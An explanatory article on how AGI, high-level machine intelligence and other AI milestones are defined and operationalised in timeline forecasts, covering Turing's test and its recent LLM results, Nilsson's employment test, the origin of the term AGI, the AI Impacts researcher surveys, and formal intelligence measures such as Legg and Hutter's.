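# Defining AGI, transformative AI and other milestones in AI timeline forecasts

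## What a milestone definition is, and where the main ones came from

Researchers, companies and forecasting platforms publish estimates of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some advanced stage. These timeline forecasts are probability distributions that give, for each year, the chance that AI will have reached a stated milestone by then. Some forecasters estimate when a machine will match an ordinary person at mental work, some when machines will be able to do every job, and some when AI will make the economy grow several times faster. A date for one of these milestones is weak evidence about the date of another, so comparing forecasts requires first checking how each forecaster defines the milestone.

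### Medians and resolution

Forecasters usually summarize the distribution by its median, the date by which they give the milestone an even chance. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 percent. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with a breadth of ability comparable to a human's. Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. His median for that milestone was therefore 2028, but this doesn't mean he expected it in 2028, because half of the probability lies later. The median also doesn't show how much later. A forecaster who is nearly certain of the date to within five years and one who spreads the odds over half a century could both report a median of 2028.

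According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg also expects "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, up to new scientific theories and symphonies. Both estimates reflect the same view of the technology and differ only in the milestone.

If one definition is strictly harder than another, any AI that meets the harder one also meets the easier one. The harder milestone therefore cannot be more likely than the easier one to have arrived by any given year, and its median date cannot be earlier. Full and minimal AGI are related in this way, but many pairs of milestones are not. AI might automate most scientific research while still being unable to clean a hotel room, or it might replace most office workers before it does much for science. For such pairs, forecasters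 must also predict which milestone will come first.

A forecast's resolution is the decision, under stated rules, about whether the event has happened. Suppose one person gives AGI by 2030 an 80 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. If they never agreed on what AGI is, they can look at the same machine in 2030 and both claim to have been right. Legg described a milder version of this problem on Google DeepMind's podcast. He said that people whose dates differ from his often turn out to be using a different definition, and that in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen.

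A definition in words rarely settles a dispute, so forecasters turn it into an operationalization, a version concrete enough to check. Legg's has two stages. The AI first takes a large set of cognitive tests for which typical human performance is known, and it must pass all of them. Then a team with access to the system's internals spends a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot. If the team finds none, Legg would call the system AGI for practical purposes. This is far easier to check than the one-line definition, but it still requires some judgment. Someone must decide whether people can "typically" do an unusual task, and the result depends on how hard the team searches.

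### What a definition has to fix

A milestone definition states what must be true for the milestone to count as reached. Its author first has to choose what to measure. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a dated table of wordings from 1947 to 2025, sorts definitions into four types by what they measure: human-like thought processes, generality (whether the AI can learn tasks it has not seen), performance on tasks, and impact on society. The author also has to choose how much the definition covers, from a handful of tests to every job. A definition that says "better than humans" needs a comparison class, the group of people whom the AI must match: typical adults, skilled workers, top experts or all of humanity.

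A milestone definition also depends on its conditions. An AI that succeeds only half the time, or costs ten times a worker's wage, may or may not count. The unit may be a single model, a model inside a harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts), or thousands of copies working together. The milestone can be dated to when the capability exists in a laboratory, when firms use it, or when its effects appear in economic statistics. The author can name a judge or let anyone decide whether the milestone has been reached.

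Few definitions settle all of this. METR's *AGI*, a short overview by a research organization that tests AI systems, defines AGI as AI that "automates" almost all non-physical work as well as an expert would do it, even on complicated projects that take months. This specifies the measure (work), the breadth, the comparison class and the task length. It leaves open the cost, the speed, whether one model must do all the work or many can share it, and who judges whether the milestone has been reached. "Automates" could mean that the AI is able to do the work or that it is already doing it, and the two could be years apart.

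The milestones that come up most often in timeline forecasts are these:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in the large surveys of AI researchers: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labor (FAOL), in the same surveys: every occupation could be fully automated.
- AGI: AI with broad ability comparable to a human's, at a threshold that varies by author.
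- Transformative AI (TAI): AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Superhuman coder: an AI system that does the coding work of AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence (ASI): AI far better than the best humans, or than humanity as a whole, at nearly all cognitive tasks.

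AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, lists several more milestones, including AI that automates scientific research and AI that humans can no longer control.

### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing faced the problem of definition before the field had a name. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" and drops it within a paragraph. Turing argued that if the meaning of "think" lies in how people use the word, the question would have to be answered by a Gallup poll. He thought this absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

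In Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. The criterion compares two error rates, with no fixed pass mark or time limit. In the version that experimenters now treat as standard, an interrogator talks to one human and one machine and tries to pick the human, whose sex no longer matters.

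The well-known numbers come from a separate prediction, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with about 10<sup>9</sup> bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. That much storage is about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of the day. This is a nearly complete timeline forecast, with a date, a time limit, a type of judge and a threshold. It lacks a probability, since Turing wrote only "I believe". The threshold is lenient, because an interrogator who is right 70 percent of the time is still doing much better than guessing.

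For decades no system convincingly passed the Turing test. That changed with large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous collections of it. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2023) described a public online game in which OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best prompt, passed as human 49.7 percent of the time, against 66 percent for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a later controlled experiment in which each interrogator talked to a single partner for five minutes. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, real people 67 percent, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22 percent. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass for GPT-4 because interrogators did no better than chance at identifying it. However, GPT-4 scored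 13 points below the real people, and that comparison is closer to Turing's wording.

The three-party game is harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it with a real person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 284 participants, who were undergraduates or paid volunteers from the online platform Prolific. In 254 of the 1,023 games, the machine was GPT-4.5 prompted to play a persona, and interrogators chose it over the human 73 percent of the time. The prompt described an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and lacks "expansive world knowledge". The result depended on this persona, since the same model won only 36 percent of its games when its prompt contained little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human.

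Their figures also test Turing's forecast. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator correctly picked the human, and Turing's condition is met when that share is 70 percent or lower.

| Machine player | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31% | 24% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72% | 58% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 74% | 53% |
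| ELIZA | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 83% | 75% |

With the persona, both newer models clear Turing's mark, a quarter of a century later than he predicted. Without it, they clear the mark against online volunteers and just miss it against students, though each of those figures rests on only 53 to 76 games and the misses could be due to chance. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have benefited from shared knowledge, such as campus lunch spots. Turing specified an "average interrogator" but did not say which population he meant. Surprisingly, ELIZA, a program nearly sixty years old, came within three points of the threshold, partly because many of the people who judged it human thought it too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

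Later experiments support this. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passes in Finnish, a language with comparatively little training text, but argues that the outcome never depends on the model alone. It cites a game among rock climbers in which the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) considers the possibility that a pass reflects the interrogator's limits more than the machine's abilities, and finds that GPT-5 uses the clues more accurately than GPT-4 when acting as interrogator. Whether a machine meets a milestone that relies on judges can therefore change with the judges, even if the machine stays the same.

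A deeper problem with using the game as a milestone is that a player wins by seeming human. Only 12 percent of games included questions on knowledge or reasoning, while 61 percent included small talk, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a real person. Turing partly foresaw this. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, waits thirty seconds and gives an answer that is 100 too low. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, and intelligence only indirectly, though they also consider it a fair test of whether a machine can stand in for a person in a short conversation. AISafety.info compares the task to walking exactly like a turtle, which is harder than walking faster than one. A machine well beyond human ability could fail, and GPT-4.5 passed without being generally at human level. Turing knew that the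 game might exclude a machine that thinks in its own way and called this objection "a very strong one". He replied that nobody need worry about it if some machine did pass, but this doesn't address machines that pass without general human-level ability. Some forecasting questions still include Turing tests, usually in stricter forms, among their criteria.

### Nilsson's employment test

Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, relays critics' familiar complaints that the Turing test is too behavioral, too tied to language and not grounded in the physical world. In the same issue of *AI Magazine*, Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed a replacement, which Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length. Nilsson reasoned that machines with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things humans do, including the jobs people are paid to do.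 AI programs pass his "employment test" when they can do the jobs humans ordinarily do. Until then, the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress.

A test based on jobs avoids several faults of Turing's game. It can include physical work. The lecture slides in which Nilsson presents both tests list housekeeping cleaner alongside receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. The fraction of jobs that machines can do can also rise gradually over decades, whereas the game gives only a pass or a fail, so a forecaster can attach a date to 10 percent, 50 percent or all of them. The machine also has no reason to hide its strengths, such as instant arithmetic, which would identify it as a machine in Turing's game but is useful in an accounts office. Turing himself had used a similar measure in a 1947 lecture, three years before he proposed the game. *Evolving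 definitions of powerful AI* quotes him as saying that a planned computer, the ACE, could do any job of a human computer (then a person who calculated for a living) in one ten-thousandth of the time.

The employment test doesn't restrict how the work gets done. Nilsson wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn thousands of jobs, and argued against building a special program for each. Yet a thousand special programs, one per occupation, would pass his test. The test also leaves open what "acceptably" means and whether a job with a million workers counts for more than a job with a hundred. Later definitions based on work, including the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, have both problems.

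### How AGI came to have a date

The "general" in AGI refers to the generality that Nilsson wanted but did not test for. The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference. The paper argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason from it, and replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious. He focused on replacing people because he believed they had so far limited the scale of military production by tiring, making mistakes and resisting being sent to war.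 He thought such systems might arrive within the first few decades of the twenty-first century. The earliest known use of the term therefore already came with a capability threshold, expected consequences and a rough date, though hardly anyone in AI noticed it.

The phrase came up again, independently, around 2002. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this title seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm, and in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) he recalled that the term lacked the pizazz of one like "artificial life". The obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that existing systems were "weak", and philosophers already used it,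 following John Searle, for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Another researcher, Peter Voss, remembers choosing the new term jointly with Goertzel and Legg, according to *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019). Goertzel and Legg separately credit Legg with the suggestion, so their version is better supported. They learned of Gubrud's paper only years later.

The book defined AGI loosely. According to *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, the term meant systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and learn to solve new ones. This distinguished AGI from "narrow" AI, programs built to play chess or diagnose a disease. The definition didn't specify a level of skill or a group of humans to compare the system with. It was precise enough to tell one research program from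 another, but not to date the arrival of such a system.

Legg said on Google DeepMind's podcast that he had meant the term AGI as the name of a field of study. Then people began using it online and very quickly wanted to know when AGI would come. By then the term referred to "a category of artifacts" rather than a field, so it needed a definition, and he said that perhaps he should have supplied one at the start. Others defined it according to their interests. Those who had always pictured AGI as distant and world-changing defined it by its effects on growth or society, while Legg came to see it as the point in history when machines join the same broad category of intelligence as people.

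In 2014 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom avoided the term "AGI" in a survey of experts, for fear of associating their questionnaire with particular groups or opinions, and used a newly coined term instead. Four years later OpenAI centered its corporate mission on AGI. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* traces the word from a small group of researchers, whom colleagues considered cranks, to announcements by AI companies, most recently OpenAI's in September 2026. Over that time, many people began using the word, which had referred to breadth, to imply a high level of ability too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google wants to keep the two separate. He told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By that reading AGI arrived with the language models, as he and Peter Norvig said in 2023. Joscha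 Bach, another early AGI researcher, does not consider the models general, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

People use "AGI" for an event that some place in the past, for one to which Legg gave even odds by 2028, and for METR's considerably harder standard of expert work on projects lasting months. Legg expects the disagreement to fade as systems become so widely capable that people simply call them AGI, and the word comes to mean those systems. Turing made a similar forecast in 1950, when he wrote that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Resolving such a forecast requires finding out how people talk, which is close to the Gallup poll that Turing had dismissed earlier in the same paper as a way to decide whether machines can think.

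## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of wording on dates

The largest surveys of AI researchers supply a definition and ask when AI will meet it, rather than asking what AGI is. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has led four of these surveys. The questionnaire describes human-level performance once by tasks and once by occupations. In 2023 the median answer was 2047 for the task question and 2116 for the occupation question. The two descriptions are so similar that Grace and her co-authors can't explain the 69-year gap.

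### Samples, questions and medians

Grace's team recruits people who have recently published at leading AI venues. For the first survey, in 2016, it contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) covers the next two surveys, which had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. For the 2023 survey, the team widened the pool from two venues to six, offered each respondent $50 and received replies from 15 percent of the people it contacted.

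The task question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question is about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines can do each one without help and "better and more cheaply than human workers". Both questions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The FAOL question adds that it's enough if, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work, which is if anything more lenient than the HLMI wording.

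A random subset of respondents answered each question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the one on HLMI and 774 the one on FAOL. Each person gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and then averaged the curves year by year. The survey's median is the year in which the average curve passes 50 percent. Averaging the dates instead would have been very misleading, because a few people answered "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and reports a mean answer of 784,000 years for a 50 percent chance of FAOL.

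| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

These figures come from the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). The journal version gives 2136 as the median FAOL date from the 2016 survey.

Grace ran the fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that its results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog still had no post about them in May 2026. The 2023 answers are thus the latest that AI Impacts is known to have published, and they are old for this field. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. The surveys are now better evidence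 of how wording affects dates than of the dates themselves.

### A gap in the wrong direction

The gap is stranger than its size suggests because it violates the ordering rule for milestones. A milestone that depends on another cannot have an earlier median date, or an earlier date at 10 percent or any other probability. Averaging doesn't break the rule, because if every respondent's curves obey it, the average curves do too.

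An occupation seems to be a set of tasks. A nurse takes blood, checks doses, calms relatives and so on, and machines that can do all of these better and more cheaply can do the nurse's job. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so HLMI should not arrive before FAOL. Yet the forecasts put HLMI 77 years before FAOL in the 2016 survey, 104 years before it in the 2022 survey and 69 years before it in the 2023 survey.

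The figures for the two questions come from random subsets of different sizes, so perhaps no individual contradicted themselves. But random groups of several hundred people from the same profession should hold roughly the same views.

The HLMI question covers "every task", including deciding what to do next and noticing when the routine has failed, so the need for somebody to do these things doesn't make an occupation more than its tasks. Grace and colleagues write, a little more cautiously, that achieving HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has already happened or to suggest that it is close. Even if it suggests only that FAOL is close, a gap of several decades between the two forecasts needs explaining.

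### Possible explanations

Besides the difference in definitions, only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Anyone who fears a disaster that would halt research should therefore give a later date for FAOL. A rough calculation shows that this can't explain much of the gap. When Adamczewski reconstructed the original analysis, the average FAOL curve reached 20 percent in 2051, while HLMI reaches 50 percent in 2047. If the two milestones were the same event and the assumption about disruption were the only difference, respondents would need to expect a 60 percent chance that a disaster derails science by mid-century to bring 50 percent down to 20, and few AI researchers are likely to be that pessimistic.

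The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. Before dating FAOL, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name and date an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Full automation can arrive no earlier than automation of the hardest occupation, and this sequence makes people look for that occupation just before they answer. The largest group of answers, 91 of them, named jobs in computing and mathematics, the category closest to the respondents' own work. The HLMI question did not follow a similar series of questions, so people may have answered it with fairly ordinary tasks in mind. If so, the HLMI date is too early for what the definition literally requires. A future survey could test this by asking half the sample to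 name the hardest task they can think of before they date HLMI.

Grace and colleagues' preprint raises two more possibilities, based on testing the questions on people. One is that respondents may think of occupations as involving physical work but of tasks as mostly mental. This probably contributes to the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, but the same survey asked about 39 specific tasks, and respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house within 17 years. The longest wait for any of the 39 was 27 years, for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Researchers' dates for particular tasks, even physical ones, were therefore no later than about 2050, which is close to their HLMI date and far from their FAOL date.

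The other possibility is that some respondents took FAOL to mean that employers have actually automated every job, despite the instruction to think of feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), makes this mistake when it states that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The report is weak evidence of how AI researchers read the question, because language models drafted most of its text, which human researchers then checked and revised. But the error is a good reason to take figures and definitions from the survey itself.

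The individual answers to the FAOL question are also consistent with respondents having understood it in different ways. Adamczewski found that the fitted curves' probabilities for 2080 or 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The median of 2116 is roughly where the average of the two clusters reaches 50%, so few respondents may hold a view close to it. This split would be expected if some respondents were thinking of feasibility and others of adoption, but a real disagreement about what machines will be able to do would look the same. The HLMI answers also vary widely but don't split into two clusters.

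Nobody has yet run the experiments that would separate these explanations. Question order and confusion with adoption seem the most promising, because both would push the FAOL date much later.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The surveys also tested the effect of wording. The team asked half the respondents for the number of years until a given probability of HLMI, such as 50 percent, and the other half for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, such as 20. A person with a settled opinion would give consistent answers to both questions. In the 2023 survey, however, answers to the first put a 50 percent chance of HLMI at 2040, and answers to the second put it at 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both versions equal weight, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which is more accurate.

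The effect appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. This table, from Adamczewski, gives the median response to each question in 2023.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

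Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of arriving typically gave a date 20 years away. Those asked for the probability that it would arrive within 20 years typically said 30 percent. One likely reason is that respondents who doubt the milestone will ever arrive can enter a low percentage when the years are fixed. When the probabilities are fixed, they are asked for a year by which it has a 90 percent chance, and only a handful answered "never".

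The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in both halves of the table, so this framing effect doesn't explain it. The typical respondent's 10 percent dates are 5 years away for HLMI and 40 years away for FAOL. In the averaged 2023 results, the 10 percent dates are only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037. That smaller gap isn't good evidence that researchers roughly agree about the earliest plausible date, because a small minority with very early dates is enough to lift an average to 10 percent.

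Other influences on the HLMI date are about as large as the framing effect. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. The date moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's launch. The gap between the dates for "tasks" and "occupations" is several times larger than any of these.

The date someone quotes from the survey therefore depends heavily on which question they choose, and nearly everyone chooses the one about HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He proposes treating the two questions as two framings of one event and pooling the answers, which gives a median of 2073 when he also replaces the average curve with the median one. Pooling makes sense if respondents had the same event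 in mind for both questions, but if some of them were dating adoption, 2073 combines forecasts of two different events and doesn't estimate the date of either.

### One name for several milestones

The term "HLMI" comes from a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined it as a machine intelligence that equals or surpasses a typical person in most professions. This is less demanding than the definition in Grace's surveys, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI in this earlier sense an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050.

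The harder definition of HLMI in the 2016 survey could by itself explain why its median date, 2061, was later, even if experts had not become more pessimistic. So could the choice of respondents. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey were participants in a conference on AGI, who might be inclined to expect it early, and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. Because the two surveys differ in both definition and respondents, their dates can't show how much each matters.

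*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used a third version, asking machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now. The survey's even-chance date was 2060. Grace's team got nearly the same dates in 2016 and 2022 when asking about every task, so the word "almost" seems to have made no difference. Yet when Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked about two percentages in one survey, the medians were 25 years for automating 90 percent of human tasks and 50 years for 99 percent. People may pay attention to the last few percent only when a survey asks about both thresholds together.

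### Comparing forecasts that use different definitions

The ordering rule determines only which of two dates should be earlier. To find out how much two forecasters really disagree, we also need to know how far apart each of them places the milestones. Suppose one forecaster expects an easier milestone in 2030, another expects a harder one in 2041, and both think the harder milestone will come 8 years after the easier one. The first forecaster then expects the harder milestone in 2038, so 3 of the 11 years between their dates are real disagreement and the other 8 come from the definitions.

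The same method can reveal a hidden disagreement. If both forecasters had said 2035, one for the easier milestone and the other for the harder, they would seem to agree but would be 8 years apart on the same milestone.

The calculation is less simple when the forecasters expect different gaps between the milestones. If the second forecaster expects a gap of only 4 years, they put the easier milestone in 2037, 7 years after the first forecaster does, although the two still differ by only 3 years on the harder one. No single figure describes their disagreement, because they also disagree about how quickly one milestone leads to the next. Adding a median gap to a median date also doesn't generally give the exact median for the later milestone, so it's better to ask each forecaster for both dates than to calculate one from the other. Shane Legg's estimates are useful because they cover both minimal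 and full AGI.

Some definitions can't be put in order. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that three prominent definitions of AGI measure three different quantities and are not competing estimates of one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel surveyed in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI in some ways, because the system doesn't have to do physical work, has to beat professionals on only 90 percent of the useful tasks in each occupation, and may cost up to five times as much as human labor. It is harder to meet in other ways, because the system must be commercially available and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile. (A footnote on the same page instead gives the standard as "top human performance.")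 The experts' median was 2050, which looks close to the 2047 given by Grace's respondents.

However, the 2050 date is conditional on more than half the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that only an 80 percent chance. For an overall chance of 50 percent, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5 percent, since 0.8 × 62.5 = 50. The experts put the conditional chance at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions. Even so, the 2026 panel's date is about ten years later than the 2023 researchers' date, for a milestone that is in most respects easier. An easier milestone should come earlier, so the two groups probably disagree by more than the headline dates show.

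Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain some but not all of the disagreement about AGI dates. They note that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Grace's data support this, because respondents who read the same version of the HLMI question still gave very different answers. Asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have an even chance of existing, respondents at the 15th percentile said 7 years and those at the 85th said 50. For FAOL the corresponding answers were 20 and 200 years. The 2023 survey also asked some respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44 percent of them said "Not much".

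## General intelligence as a formula or a test score

The researchers surveyed had to decide for themselves what "every task" includes. Some definitions avoid this by expressing general intelligence as a number. A 2007 formula adds up an agent's success in every environment a computer could simulate. François Chollet's 2019 definition measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. A 2025 set of tests grades AI on ten mental abilities psychologists have identified in people.

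A number is convenient for forecasting because forecasters can plot it against time, but someone still has to choose how much each environment, skill or ability counts. In the 2025 tests, changing the averaging method changes the score by more than the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gathered informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter then wrote it as a formula:

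Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. No environment pays more than 1 in total.
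- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that keep to the limit on rewards. The Σ means that we add up the results for all of them.
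- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated rule also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

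A toy example with three environments shows how the formula works. The first rewards the agent whenever it switches between "up" and "down". The second is a playground slide, where the agent gets a small reward for each turn it rests at the bottom. Climbing brings no reward until the agent slides down, when it gets a much larger one. The third is chess. The first two environments are based on Legg and Hutter's examples, but all the numbers are invented.

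| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward: chess program | Reward: short-sighted learner | Reward: planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Slide | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 20 bits | about 1/1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.000001** | **0.106** | **0.138** |

The planner beats the short-sighted learner because it gives up a small reward now for a larger one later. The chess program plays perfectly but comes last by a wide margin because its one skill has almost no weight. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learning program.

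Nobody can calculate the exact total, because there are infinitely many environments to try and no general method can find the shortest program for each one. Finding it would require knowing which of the shorter candidates will ever finish running. A practical test would have to run the agent in a sample of environments and use a cruder measure of complexity. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building one "is not straightforward".

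The choice of reference machine is a more serious difficulty. If we replace the machine in the toy case with one that has the rules of chess built in, chess takes 2 bits to describe, switching takes 20 and the slide takes 21. The chess program's total rises to 0.25 and the planner's falls to about 0.000001, although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter knew about this but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple.

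Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that in general the effect has no useful limit. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They imagined an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward forever. AIXI scores close to zero on a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. On another machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but they call the measure "entirely subjective" without a rule for picking a natural one, and nobody has found a satisfactory rule.

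Others object to the weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Under these weights, the simplest environments supply most of the total score, and they may have little in common with a hospital or a law office.

Universal intelligence also has no threshold for dating a milestone. Nobody knows what a person would score, so the obvious threshold, human level, has no known value. Legg and Hutter even suggested that people might not do much better than some machine-learning programs, because so much of the human brain is specialized for human senses. They wanted a measure that was "in no way anthropocentric", and theirs can rank agents in theory but can't show when AI has caught up with people. Legg's later definition of minimal AGI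 uses typical human performance as its standard.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

Legg and Hutter didn't care how an agent came by its abilities. They accepted that a gigantic table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough across environments. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, disagreed. A developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone reveals little about how a system would cope with something new. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

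(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average contribution over a chosen range of tasks. Generalization difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already met. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning the task. Suppose two systems with no relevant priors reach the same skill at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000. If we measure experience in rounds, the first is a thousand times as intelligent on that task.

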